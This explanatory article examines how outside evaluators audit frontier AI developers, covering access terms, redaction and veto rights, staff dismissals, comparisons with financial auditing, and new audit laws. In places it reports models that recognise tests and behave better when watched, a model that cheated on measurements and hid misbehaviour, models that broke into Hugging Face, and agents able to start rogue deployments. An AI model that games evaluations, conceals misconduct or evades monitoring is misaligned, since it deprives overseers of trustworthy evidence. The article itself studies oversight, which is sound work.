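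| Transluce, for six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so it is a likely place for a model to learn to cheat. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But Mother Jones noted a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

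Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, but not because it is unfavourable. This restriction is valuable, but Apollo would have trouble telling if OpenAI broke it. Security and intellectual property cover much of what an AI company knows, and an outsider can't judge a reason for withholding a document without some idea of what it contains.

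Apollo's staff can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. For an employee with a serious safety concern, embedded assessors could have been safer to approach than a journalist, but she may be reluctant to talk if OpenAI will find out before she has said much.

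Goodfire's pilot is different because its researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs and improve alignment. They will also publish some of what they learn. Their work could make the models safer, but Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, and an organisation that helps fix a model isn't well placed to judge whether the fixes worked.

### Was this employee-like access?

Von Arx objected that the assessors' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Messages can show what employees thought before they knew an outsider would ask. Internal documents at Boeing, for example, helped shareholders argue that the board had neglected safety.

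Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may have a grievance, but he knows better than most people what the investigators needed.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't yet approved, and ask for official statements confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

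The critics are right that the pilots don't fulfil the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but METR's October proposal had already described in some detail what METR would need. Mowshowitz reasonably welcomed the pilots as valuable work by credible organisations that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow, but said they didn't meet Altman's commitment.

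Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This could help outsiders judge the agreement's other terms. Transluce also plans a fuller assessment with OpenAI in early 2027. If OpenAI has declined only a few requests by then, and for good reasons, the agreement's restrictions will look less important.

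### What a financial auditor can demand

Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A financial auditor's access is backed by law. The UK's Companies Act 2006 gives auditors the right to see a company's books, accounts and vouchers at all times, and to require any employee to provide information and explanations. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor a misleading answer on an important point commits a crime and faces up to two years in prison. In the United States, securities rules forbid directors and officers of public companies from misleading their auditors.

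Apollo may interview only the OpenAI employees whom the company approves. An auditor who could question only sales managers picked by the client would probably refuse to sign the accounts.

An outside evaluator's refusal also hurts a company much more in finance than in AI. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so when EY refused to sign Wirecard's in 2020, the company collapsed within days. Anthropic could still release Claude Opus 4.6 after Apollo declined to assess it.

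Even with a legal right of access, evaluators might not press for the evidence they need. EY could have insisted on an answer from Wirecard's bank years earlier and didn't. Lawmakers would also have to decide which records an AI developer must keep, since a right to see records doesn't help if the company never made them. Accounting law can list ledgers and invoices because businesses have used them for centuries, but developers differ in how they log training runs.

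### When the model recognises the test

Giving evaluators more access can't fully solve evaluation awareness. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and may put what they infer the evaluators want ahead of users' instructions.

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied how well models can tell a test from real use and how readily they do so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at a frontier AI developer and has chances to sabotage safety research. The institute tested three Claude models and GPT-5 but could read the full chain of thought only for the Claude models, so GPT-5 could have written down a suspicion that it was being tested without the institute seeing it.

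Newer models often suspect that they are being evaluated. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model with a hidden harmful goal misbehaves in 10% of tests when it has no suspicion, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a share s of the tests, the probability that it passes n of them is

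P(passes all n tests) = (1 − 0.1 × (1 − s))ⁿ

The table shows how much an evaluator would learn from 100 clean tests if they started at even odds and assumed that a harmless model always passes.

| Share of tests the model suspects | Chance that a harmful model passes all 100 | Belief that the model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 96% | 67% | 60% |
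| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Running more tests helps as long as there are some the model doesn't suspect. If it suspects 96% of them, a harmful model would have about a 2% chance of passing 1,000 tests. This assumes that the unsuspected tests are a random mixture. If they are all of one kind, and even a harmful model would behave well on that kind, going from 100 tests to 1,000 adds nothing.

The institute's 96% is not quite the s in the formula, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a lower figure wouldn't necessarily be reassuring.

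Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. With access to the model's activations, evaluators can look for signs of this awareness, then try suppressing them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The method is promising, but it works only if evaluators have correctly identified what the activations represent.

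### Claims that tests of behaviour can't establish

Seth and Sankarapu go further and argue that tests of behaviour can't verify some safety claims, however well evaluators design them. Behaviour can show that a model has an ability, or put limits on how biased its answers are, but it can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during every test leaves the same record as one that never had it. In that case the likelihood ratio of a clean record is exactly 1, as in the last row of the table.

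Seth and Sankarapu's argument is correct for a model that recognises every test and always behaves well when it does. It is too strong for a model that sometimes fails to recognise a test, since that model's clean record is still some evidence. They limit the claim to the most serious risks and accept that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to provide the missing evidence. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a model has no hidden objective.

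They also examined seven laws and other governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Each one assumed evaluators could verify at least one thing that their usual access doesn't let them verify. They based the comparison on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025 and left out unusual individual arrangements, so it doesn't count the access METR now has at Anthropic.

Embedded evaluators can avoid part of the problem by studying real work instead of tests. One of the four claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A model may suspect a test during real work too, but if it behaves well whenever it does, the company at least gets good behaviour in that work. The evidence is weaker for situations that haven't come up yet, such as a chance to escape human control permanently.

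## What may outside evaluators tell the public?

An embedded evaluator may read a developer's training records and interview its staff, but her contract usually limits what she can disclose. Developers rarely publish these contracts, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts define confidential information to include the agreement's terms, the evaluator's own work and almost anything the evaluator learns about the company. Evaluators may use their findings in non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

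### Five limits on what evaluators can say

Confidentiality is the mildest limit on what evaluators may tell the public. Without it, few developers would show outsiders an unreleased model or a weakness in their safeguards. Evaluators also have their own systems for keeping secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

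But confidentiality can hide a bad finding. Under OpenAI's excerpts, outputs are confidential if they come from a model version the public can't use. If an evaluator finds that an early version sabotages code, and OpenAI retrains the model before launch, the evaluator needs permission to publish the early results, even if staff used that version for months. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

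Developers also want to read a report before publication to catch confidential information or factual mistakes. A company that has seen a critical draft can argue about its wording, or send comments so late that the report misses the model's launch. An evaluator who hopes to test the company's next model has some reason to drop a word like "serious" if the company objects to it.

A right of redaction lets the company remove passages from an evaluator's report. The company has good reason to cut instructions for getting past its safeguards, or a training method that competitors would copy. But most new evidence about an unreleased model is non-public, so a right to remove non-public information can also let the company cut an embarrassing test result.

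Limits on using employees' remarks are easier to overlook. An engineer may be wrong about another team's work, and she will speak more freely if she doesn't expect her remarks to be published. OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers anything the company discloses to an evaluator, which probably includes such remarks. OpenAI's embedded assessors can request official statements instead. These may be more accurate, but the managers who approve them could leave out the engineer's opinion that a test was useless.

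A veto lets the company stop the whole report. This could be justified if even the conclusion were dangerous, for instance if attackers could learn from it which released model would help them make a weapon. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but it also requires written approval, which amounts to a veto. It could use that veto to block a report that was only embarrassing.

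### Missing reports and edited ones

A veto over publication gives a company more power than a right of redaction, but a secretly edited report can mislead readers more than a missing one. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, an evaluator finds 80% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm, and developers block every unfavourable report. A favourable report should then lower a reader's estimate that the model is flawed from 50% to about 17% (0.2 / 1.2), just as it would without the veto. If developers could instead secretly delete any mention of the flaw and publish the rest, sound and flawed models would get identical reports, and the reader's estimate should stay at 50%.

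The harm from a veto comes from the reports that readers never see. Say a fifth of favourable reports also fail to appear, for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. A reader who knows an evaluation took place but sees no report should then raise her estimate of the chance that the model is flawed to about 81%. If she thinks there was a 10% chance that anyone evaluated the model, she should raise her estimate to only 52%. Keeping an evaluation secret therefore protects a company that blocks the report. Transluce avoided this problem by announcing its OpenAI pilot before the work began.

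### Four sets of terms

Three METR publications and Transluce's agreement illustrate how much these terms vary.

| Document (2026) | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | Approved the report without changing its conclusions or tone |
| METR on misalignment risk at Anthropic, October | Veto the review | Removed nothing |
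| METR on the pace of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information, but not the overall conclusions about risk | Redacted much of the most informative evidence |
| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests, report still to come | Request redactions; keep out results on internal-only models | Not yet known |

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating left METR with three very different measurements. METR and OpenAI had informally agreed that the teams would check for secrets and leave the conclusions alone. The teams did so, but OpenAI could legally have done otherwise. METR therefore told readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

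Some of METR's conclusions relied on information that OpenAI could have kept private. METR based its judgment that the model couldn't fully automate AI research partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved and hid it. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company able to catch such behaviour would probably catch worse. If METR had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same incidents, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it, and readers might have seen little more than the test scores.

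### METR's October review of Anthropic

On 20 October METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

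That agreement had a limited basis. METR wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, and a conclusion that depends on models having weak capabilities stops holding as they improve. Anthropic also left some examples out of the public version of its report that made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned of METR's judgment but couldn't examine the examples themselves.

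Anthropic deserves some credit for not using its veto on such a critical review, though it had less to fear from a reviewer who agreed that the risk was low than from one who called it high. It had also accepted criticism in May, when METR (2026) published a review that found Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. Because Anthropic planned to revise the report, METR added an updated review and listed the differences between the two versions, which let readers see what the company's response had changed.

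### The redacted evidence in November

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report, gives the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

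METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

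The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these estimates little weight because employees had put little effort into the informal polls and a company speeds up less than its individual workers do, as some of them end up waiting for others or for computing power.

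METR also acknowledged that its main estimate could be too high or too low. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up research more than METR expected.

Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress, as thezvi pointed out. METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it lacked confidence in this finding because its view of several possible obstacles had changed more than once as it received more detail. Readers would need to see the evidence to judge whether METR's final view was better founded than its earlier ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed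 estimates of the speedup, on which its team partly disagreed.

METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported. In September, Anthropic had written that "we should do everything possible to minimize the gap" between what leading developers know and what the public knows, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

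McCandlish's worry about helping other developers go faster is reasonable, because a detailed explanation of how to double the pace of AI research could increase the danger that METR was studying. But Anthropic could give the same reason for hiding evidence that was merely embarrassing. One way to tell the difference would be to let a second group of experts read the unredacted report, under the same confidentiality terms, and say whether they agreed with METR.

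### Results on models the public can't use

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is allowed to publish results only about released models. OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason for this restriction, since results about an internal model could reveal what it plans to launch. If the internal model behaves deceptively in OpenAI's tests and the released models don't, Transluce's public report will omit the deception.

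METR's November assessment would have been much weaker under this rule. It discussed three recent unreleased models, labelled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. thezvi thought the unreleased models ruled that out. When METR included them, the estimated speedup rose from Anthropic's published 1.7 to 1.9.

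Internal models can also harm outsiders directly. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and a rule against publishing results on internal-only models could have barred outside evaluators from warning the public about them.

### Telling readers what is missing

Evaluators have begun to reduce the damage from redactions by disclosing whether companies redacted anything and whether it mattered. In its report on AI agents inside four developers in February and March 2026, METR stated that none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the text said so. In November, it had to say that important information had been redacted. Some of those redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

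The evaluator has to see the full text to make such a statement. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR drew on the same passages and a private supplement in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the non-public evidence out of its report.

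A statement about redactions is most useful if the evaluator has the right to make it without the company's approval. Otherwise the company can allow harmless statements and block awkward ones. METR had this right in November, and Transluce is allowed to say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator reported its conditions the same way, readers could quickly see which reports had needed a company's approval. However, the standard doesn't oblige developers to accept better terms, so an evaluator can fully disclose its conditions and still be working under a bad contract.

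Transluce's full findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes about redactions. The committee can delay a model, but giving it the findings doesn't inform the public. EY's 2019 warning to Germany's audit regulator about Wirecard didn't reach shareholders in time either. The committee could help by stating whether the full report would change what a reader concluded from the public one.

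Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, might play a similar part. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk report but had not done so for the August report.

### What a financial auditor can publish

Financial auditors have to keep secrets too, so they don't publish their clients' contracts or their own working papers. Most of an audit report is standard wording. METR's November assessment contained far more evidence than an ordinary audit report, even after the redactions.

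An auditor's client can't edit the auditor's conclusion, and a listed company has to publish it with its accounts. The auditor can say that the accounts are fair, that they are fair except for a problem she describes, that they are not fair, or that she couldn't get enough evidence to decide. Of the four AI documents, METR's November assessment had the most similar terms, because Anthropic could remove evidence but not the overall conclusions about risk.

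A listed company in the United States can change auditors if it dislikes an audit opinion, but it has to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. The former auditor then states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's version. By contrast, OpenAI and METR could stop working together without telling the public why.

Investors can accept an auditor's opinion without seeing the evidence behind it, partly because official inspectors may later read the auditor's files. No official inspector checks whether METR interpreted Anthropic's redacted data correctly.

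### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can report only what they learn, and some of that comes from employees willing to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). According to Balesni, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

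Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and the IT department hadn't removed her access afterward.

OpenAI said that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company said that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

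The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still share something he wasn't allowed to. OpenAI hasn't published details that would let outsiders check its account, but thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a company can have good legal and ethical reasons not to discuss why it fired someone. Korbak himself believed OpenAI had fired him because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

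In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner has said he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, Balesni, Korbak and Wang asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but thezvi pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. The agreement with Apollo the following month met part of the request, because staff on the approved list can at least expect permission to talk.

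Other employees can become more careful without knowing which account is true. Someone who isn't sure what she is allowed to say will probably keep quiet about some things that the rules permit. Suppose eight employees know about a serious flaw, and fear of dismissal cuts each one's chance of mentioning it to an embedded evaluator from 30% to 10%. The chance that nobody mentions it then rises from about 6% to 43%.

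An evaluator who started at even odds that such a flaw existed, and then heard nothing about it, should put the probability at 5% if the employees aren't afraid and 30% if they are. She may not know whether they are afraid. A statement about redactions wouldn't alert her readers either, because the company would have had nothing to remove.

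## Does the audit of AI developers share the weaknesses of other audits?

Employees may also be reluctant to talk to a financial auditor, but company officers break the law if they mislead the auditor, and a listed company must publish the auditor's opinion. An AI evaluator usually has only a contract with the developer to rely on. The table compares AI evaluation with two older systems, the audit of companies listed on American stock exchanges and the FDA's approval of new drugs, and includes the audits of AI developers that Illinois will require from 2028.

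| | Audit of a US listed company | FDA approval of a new drug | AI evaluation in 2026 | AI audit in Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | A committee of the company's board | Nobody, as the FDA does every review | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The company | Drug companies, through compulsory fees, and taxpayers | Donors or the developer | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result |
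| Right to evidence | Misleading the auditor is illegal | No approval without trial data | Whatever the contract allows | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Duty to report | The company publishes the auditor's opinion | The FDA decides whether the company can sell the drug | None in general, and the developer may have a veto | The developer publishes a redacted report |
| Liability | Investors can sue the auditor | Patients can sue the company, but rarely the FDA | Mostly for breach of contract | The state can fine the developer |
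| Who supervises the checkers | The PCAOB | Congress and the courts | Nobody | No licensing body |
| How fast the subject changes | Not at all, as the year is over | Slowly | Every few weeks or months | Every few weeks or months |

### Time, supervision and a moving target

If the FDA finds a gap in a drug's trial data, it can refuse approval until the company fills it, so a delay hurts the company. An AI evaluator who runs out of time has to run a smaller test. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio, which had already reduced the scope of its assessment, got four. Under AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining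 power" and can almost dictate terms.

A financial auditor also has an easier subject, because a company's 2025 sales don't change while she checks them. Someone who audited Anthropic's models in November 2025 would have looked at Claude Opus 4.5, and over the next twelve months the company announced Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, among others. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident and automated monitoring in between. An annual audit could still work well for checking whether a safety committee meets or whether staff follow the company's rules.

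Nobody inspects AI evaluators' files the way the PCAOB inspects a sample of financial audits. Evaluators also write their own rules on conflicts of interest, as Apollo Research does in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Some of them work at Apollo, METR and Transluce, so they are asking for their own employers to be supervised, though those employers would also gain work if audits became compulsory.

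### What METR gets from the companies

METR is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and doesn't take donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously wrote that it was open to donations from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and together gave less than half of its funding.

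METR accepts free use of the companies' models for evaluations and for its own research and engineering, which would otherwise be expensive. According to NPR, METR disclosed that the free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR's access to unreleased models probably matters more than its free computing, because METR could raise money for computing but can't buy access from anyone else. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and were all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone could download. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still test their products after release, but its work would be much less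 valuable.

METR has explained how this dependence affected its work. In early 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under its agreements, any company could leave silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR also wrote that its need for good working relationships made it less inclined to challenge redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

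None of those decisions was dishonest, and an evaluator with something to hide wouldn't have published them. But a customer or regulator might well want to know which of the four companies was the least safe, and an evaluator can have a reason to avoid answering that question even if it takes no fee.

### Evaluators who sell other services

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more familiar conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would evaluate its models from inside the company. NPR reported that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. A damaging finding could therefore hurt Accenture's business. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention it.

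Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest at Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same rule for AI, so that an evaluator couldn't also sell advice or repairs to the developer it evaluates. Goodfire, which helps OpenAI debug its training runs, would then have to choose between that work and evaluating the company.

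### A small circle of experts

Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a developer. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on policy before he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Former employees know where a company keeps its records and which of its claims to doubt, but they may also have friends there. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason not to annoy it.

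Pay makes that move tempting. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete for staff directly with AI companies, which offer "skyrocketing" compensation. Cooling-off periods between jobs would reduce the conflict of interest, but in such a small field they would also keep some of the best-qualified people from doing evaluations.

Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn of an ideological "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' staff belong to the same networks and think about AI risk in similar ways. This matters most when readers rely on two evaluators to catch each other's mistakes. If each evaluator misses 20% of serious flaws and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4% of them. If there is one flaw in ten that neither would think to look for, and their other misses are unrelated, both will miss about 11%, even though each still misses 20% overall.

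Shared aims could also make evaluators too harsh. Many have ties to effective altruism. Its supporters generally favour slower AI development because they fear human extinction, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Evaluators' ties to the movement nearly made outside evaluation unacceptable to the Trump administration, whose former AI adviser David Sacks called such assessments "pseudoscience".

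So an evaluator's worry about catastrophe isn't a reason to expect leniency towards a dangerous model, but it may lead her to neglect other harms. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on catastrophic risks and overlook more common ones, such as a system that screens job applicants badly. An evaluator who shares a developer's belief that careful companies should stay at the frontier might also be slow to recommend that one of them stop.

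### Findings the companies wouldn't have chosen

Evaluators have published a good deal of information that developers would probably have preferred to keep quiet. METR reviewed Anthropic in May and October 2026 and both times found the company's arguments inadequate. SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with Astra.

METR's assessment of the four companies was also critical. It concluded that in February and March 2026 their internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made such a deployment highly robust against countermeasures, but METR expected this robustness to become easier to achieve within months. The public report did not need the companies' approval.

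These findings are evidence of independence, because evaluators who wrote only what developers wanted would not have reported them. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a harder case. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would harm a developer far more than criticism of its reasoning, so the developer would have a much stronger reason to block the report or end the relationship.

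### What Illinois will require

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US state law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the audits apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

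The law fixes several weaknesses of today's contracts. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must give her everything she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that she can have no financial interest in the developer beyond her fee, which can't depend on the result. Accenture's other work for Anthropic might therefore disqualify it.

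The auditor has to explain each way the developer broke the rules and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire her, and Kalkar and colleagues list no authority responsible for approving auditors under the law. The audit is also limited in scope. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the plans in which developers explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. Levi and colleagues describe the scope more broadly, as all the developer's obligations under the law. On either reading, a developer with an undemanding framework could get a clean report without showing that its models are safe enough.

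The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged $3 million every 48 minutes. A published list of violations might worry a publicly traded company more than the fines, because customers and shareholders would read it.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Outsiders can check the promises and incidents in these documents, but the developers write the documents themselves.

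Whistleblower rules differ more. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, while New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous reporting system, send monthly updates to employees who file reports, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. Similar summaries might have alerted Boeing's directors to problems with the 737 MAX earlier.

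Embedded evaluators may get less help from these rules. California protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but an employee who tells an outside evaluator about a danger isn't clearly covered. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had asked the company to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

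The EU's code of practice goes further than California or New York on outside evaluation, but signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign agree to use independent evaluators for models that pose serious risks, with exceptions, such as when they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Because so few experts are available, a developer may be able to use that exception often. NPR reported that EU law recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them.

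### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to assess both, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

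The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and doesn't name the auditors or set detailed standards for their tests. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, so the accord may help directors more than the public.

On 3 December the companies promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor of its choice on 31 December.

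### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would need a licence from the Department of Commerce. According to Amuse on X's opinion piece *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the July text would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to retain an IVO. Other large developers would need only an annual audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.

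The IVO would have a harder job than an auditor in Illinois, because it would judge whether the developer's framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to review the IVOs' capacity and independence every year.

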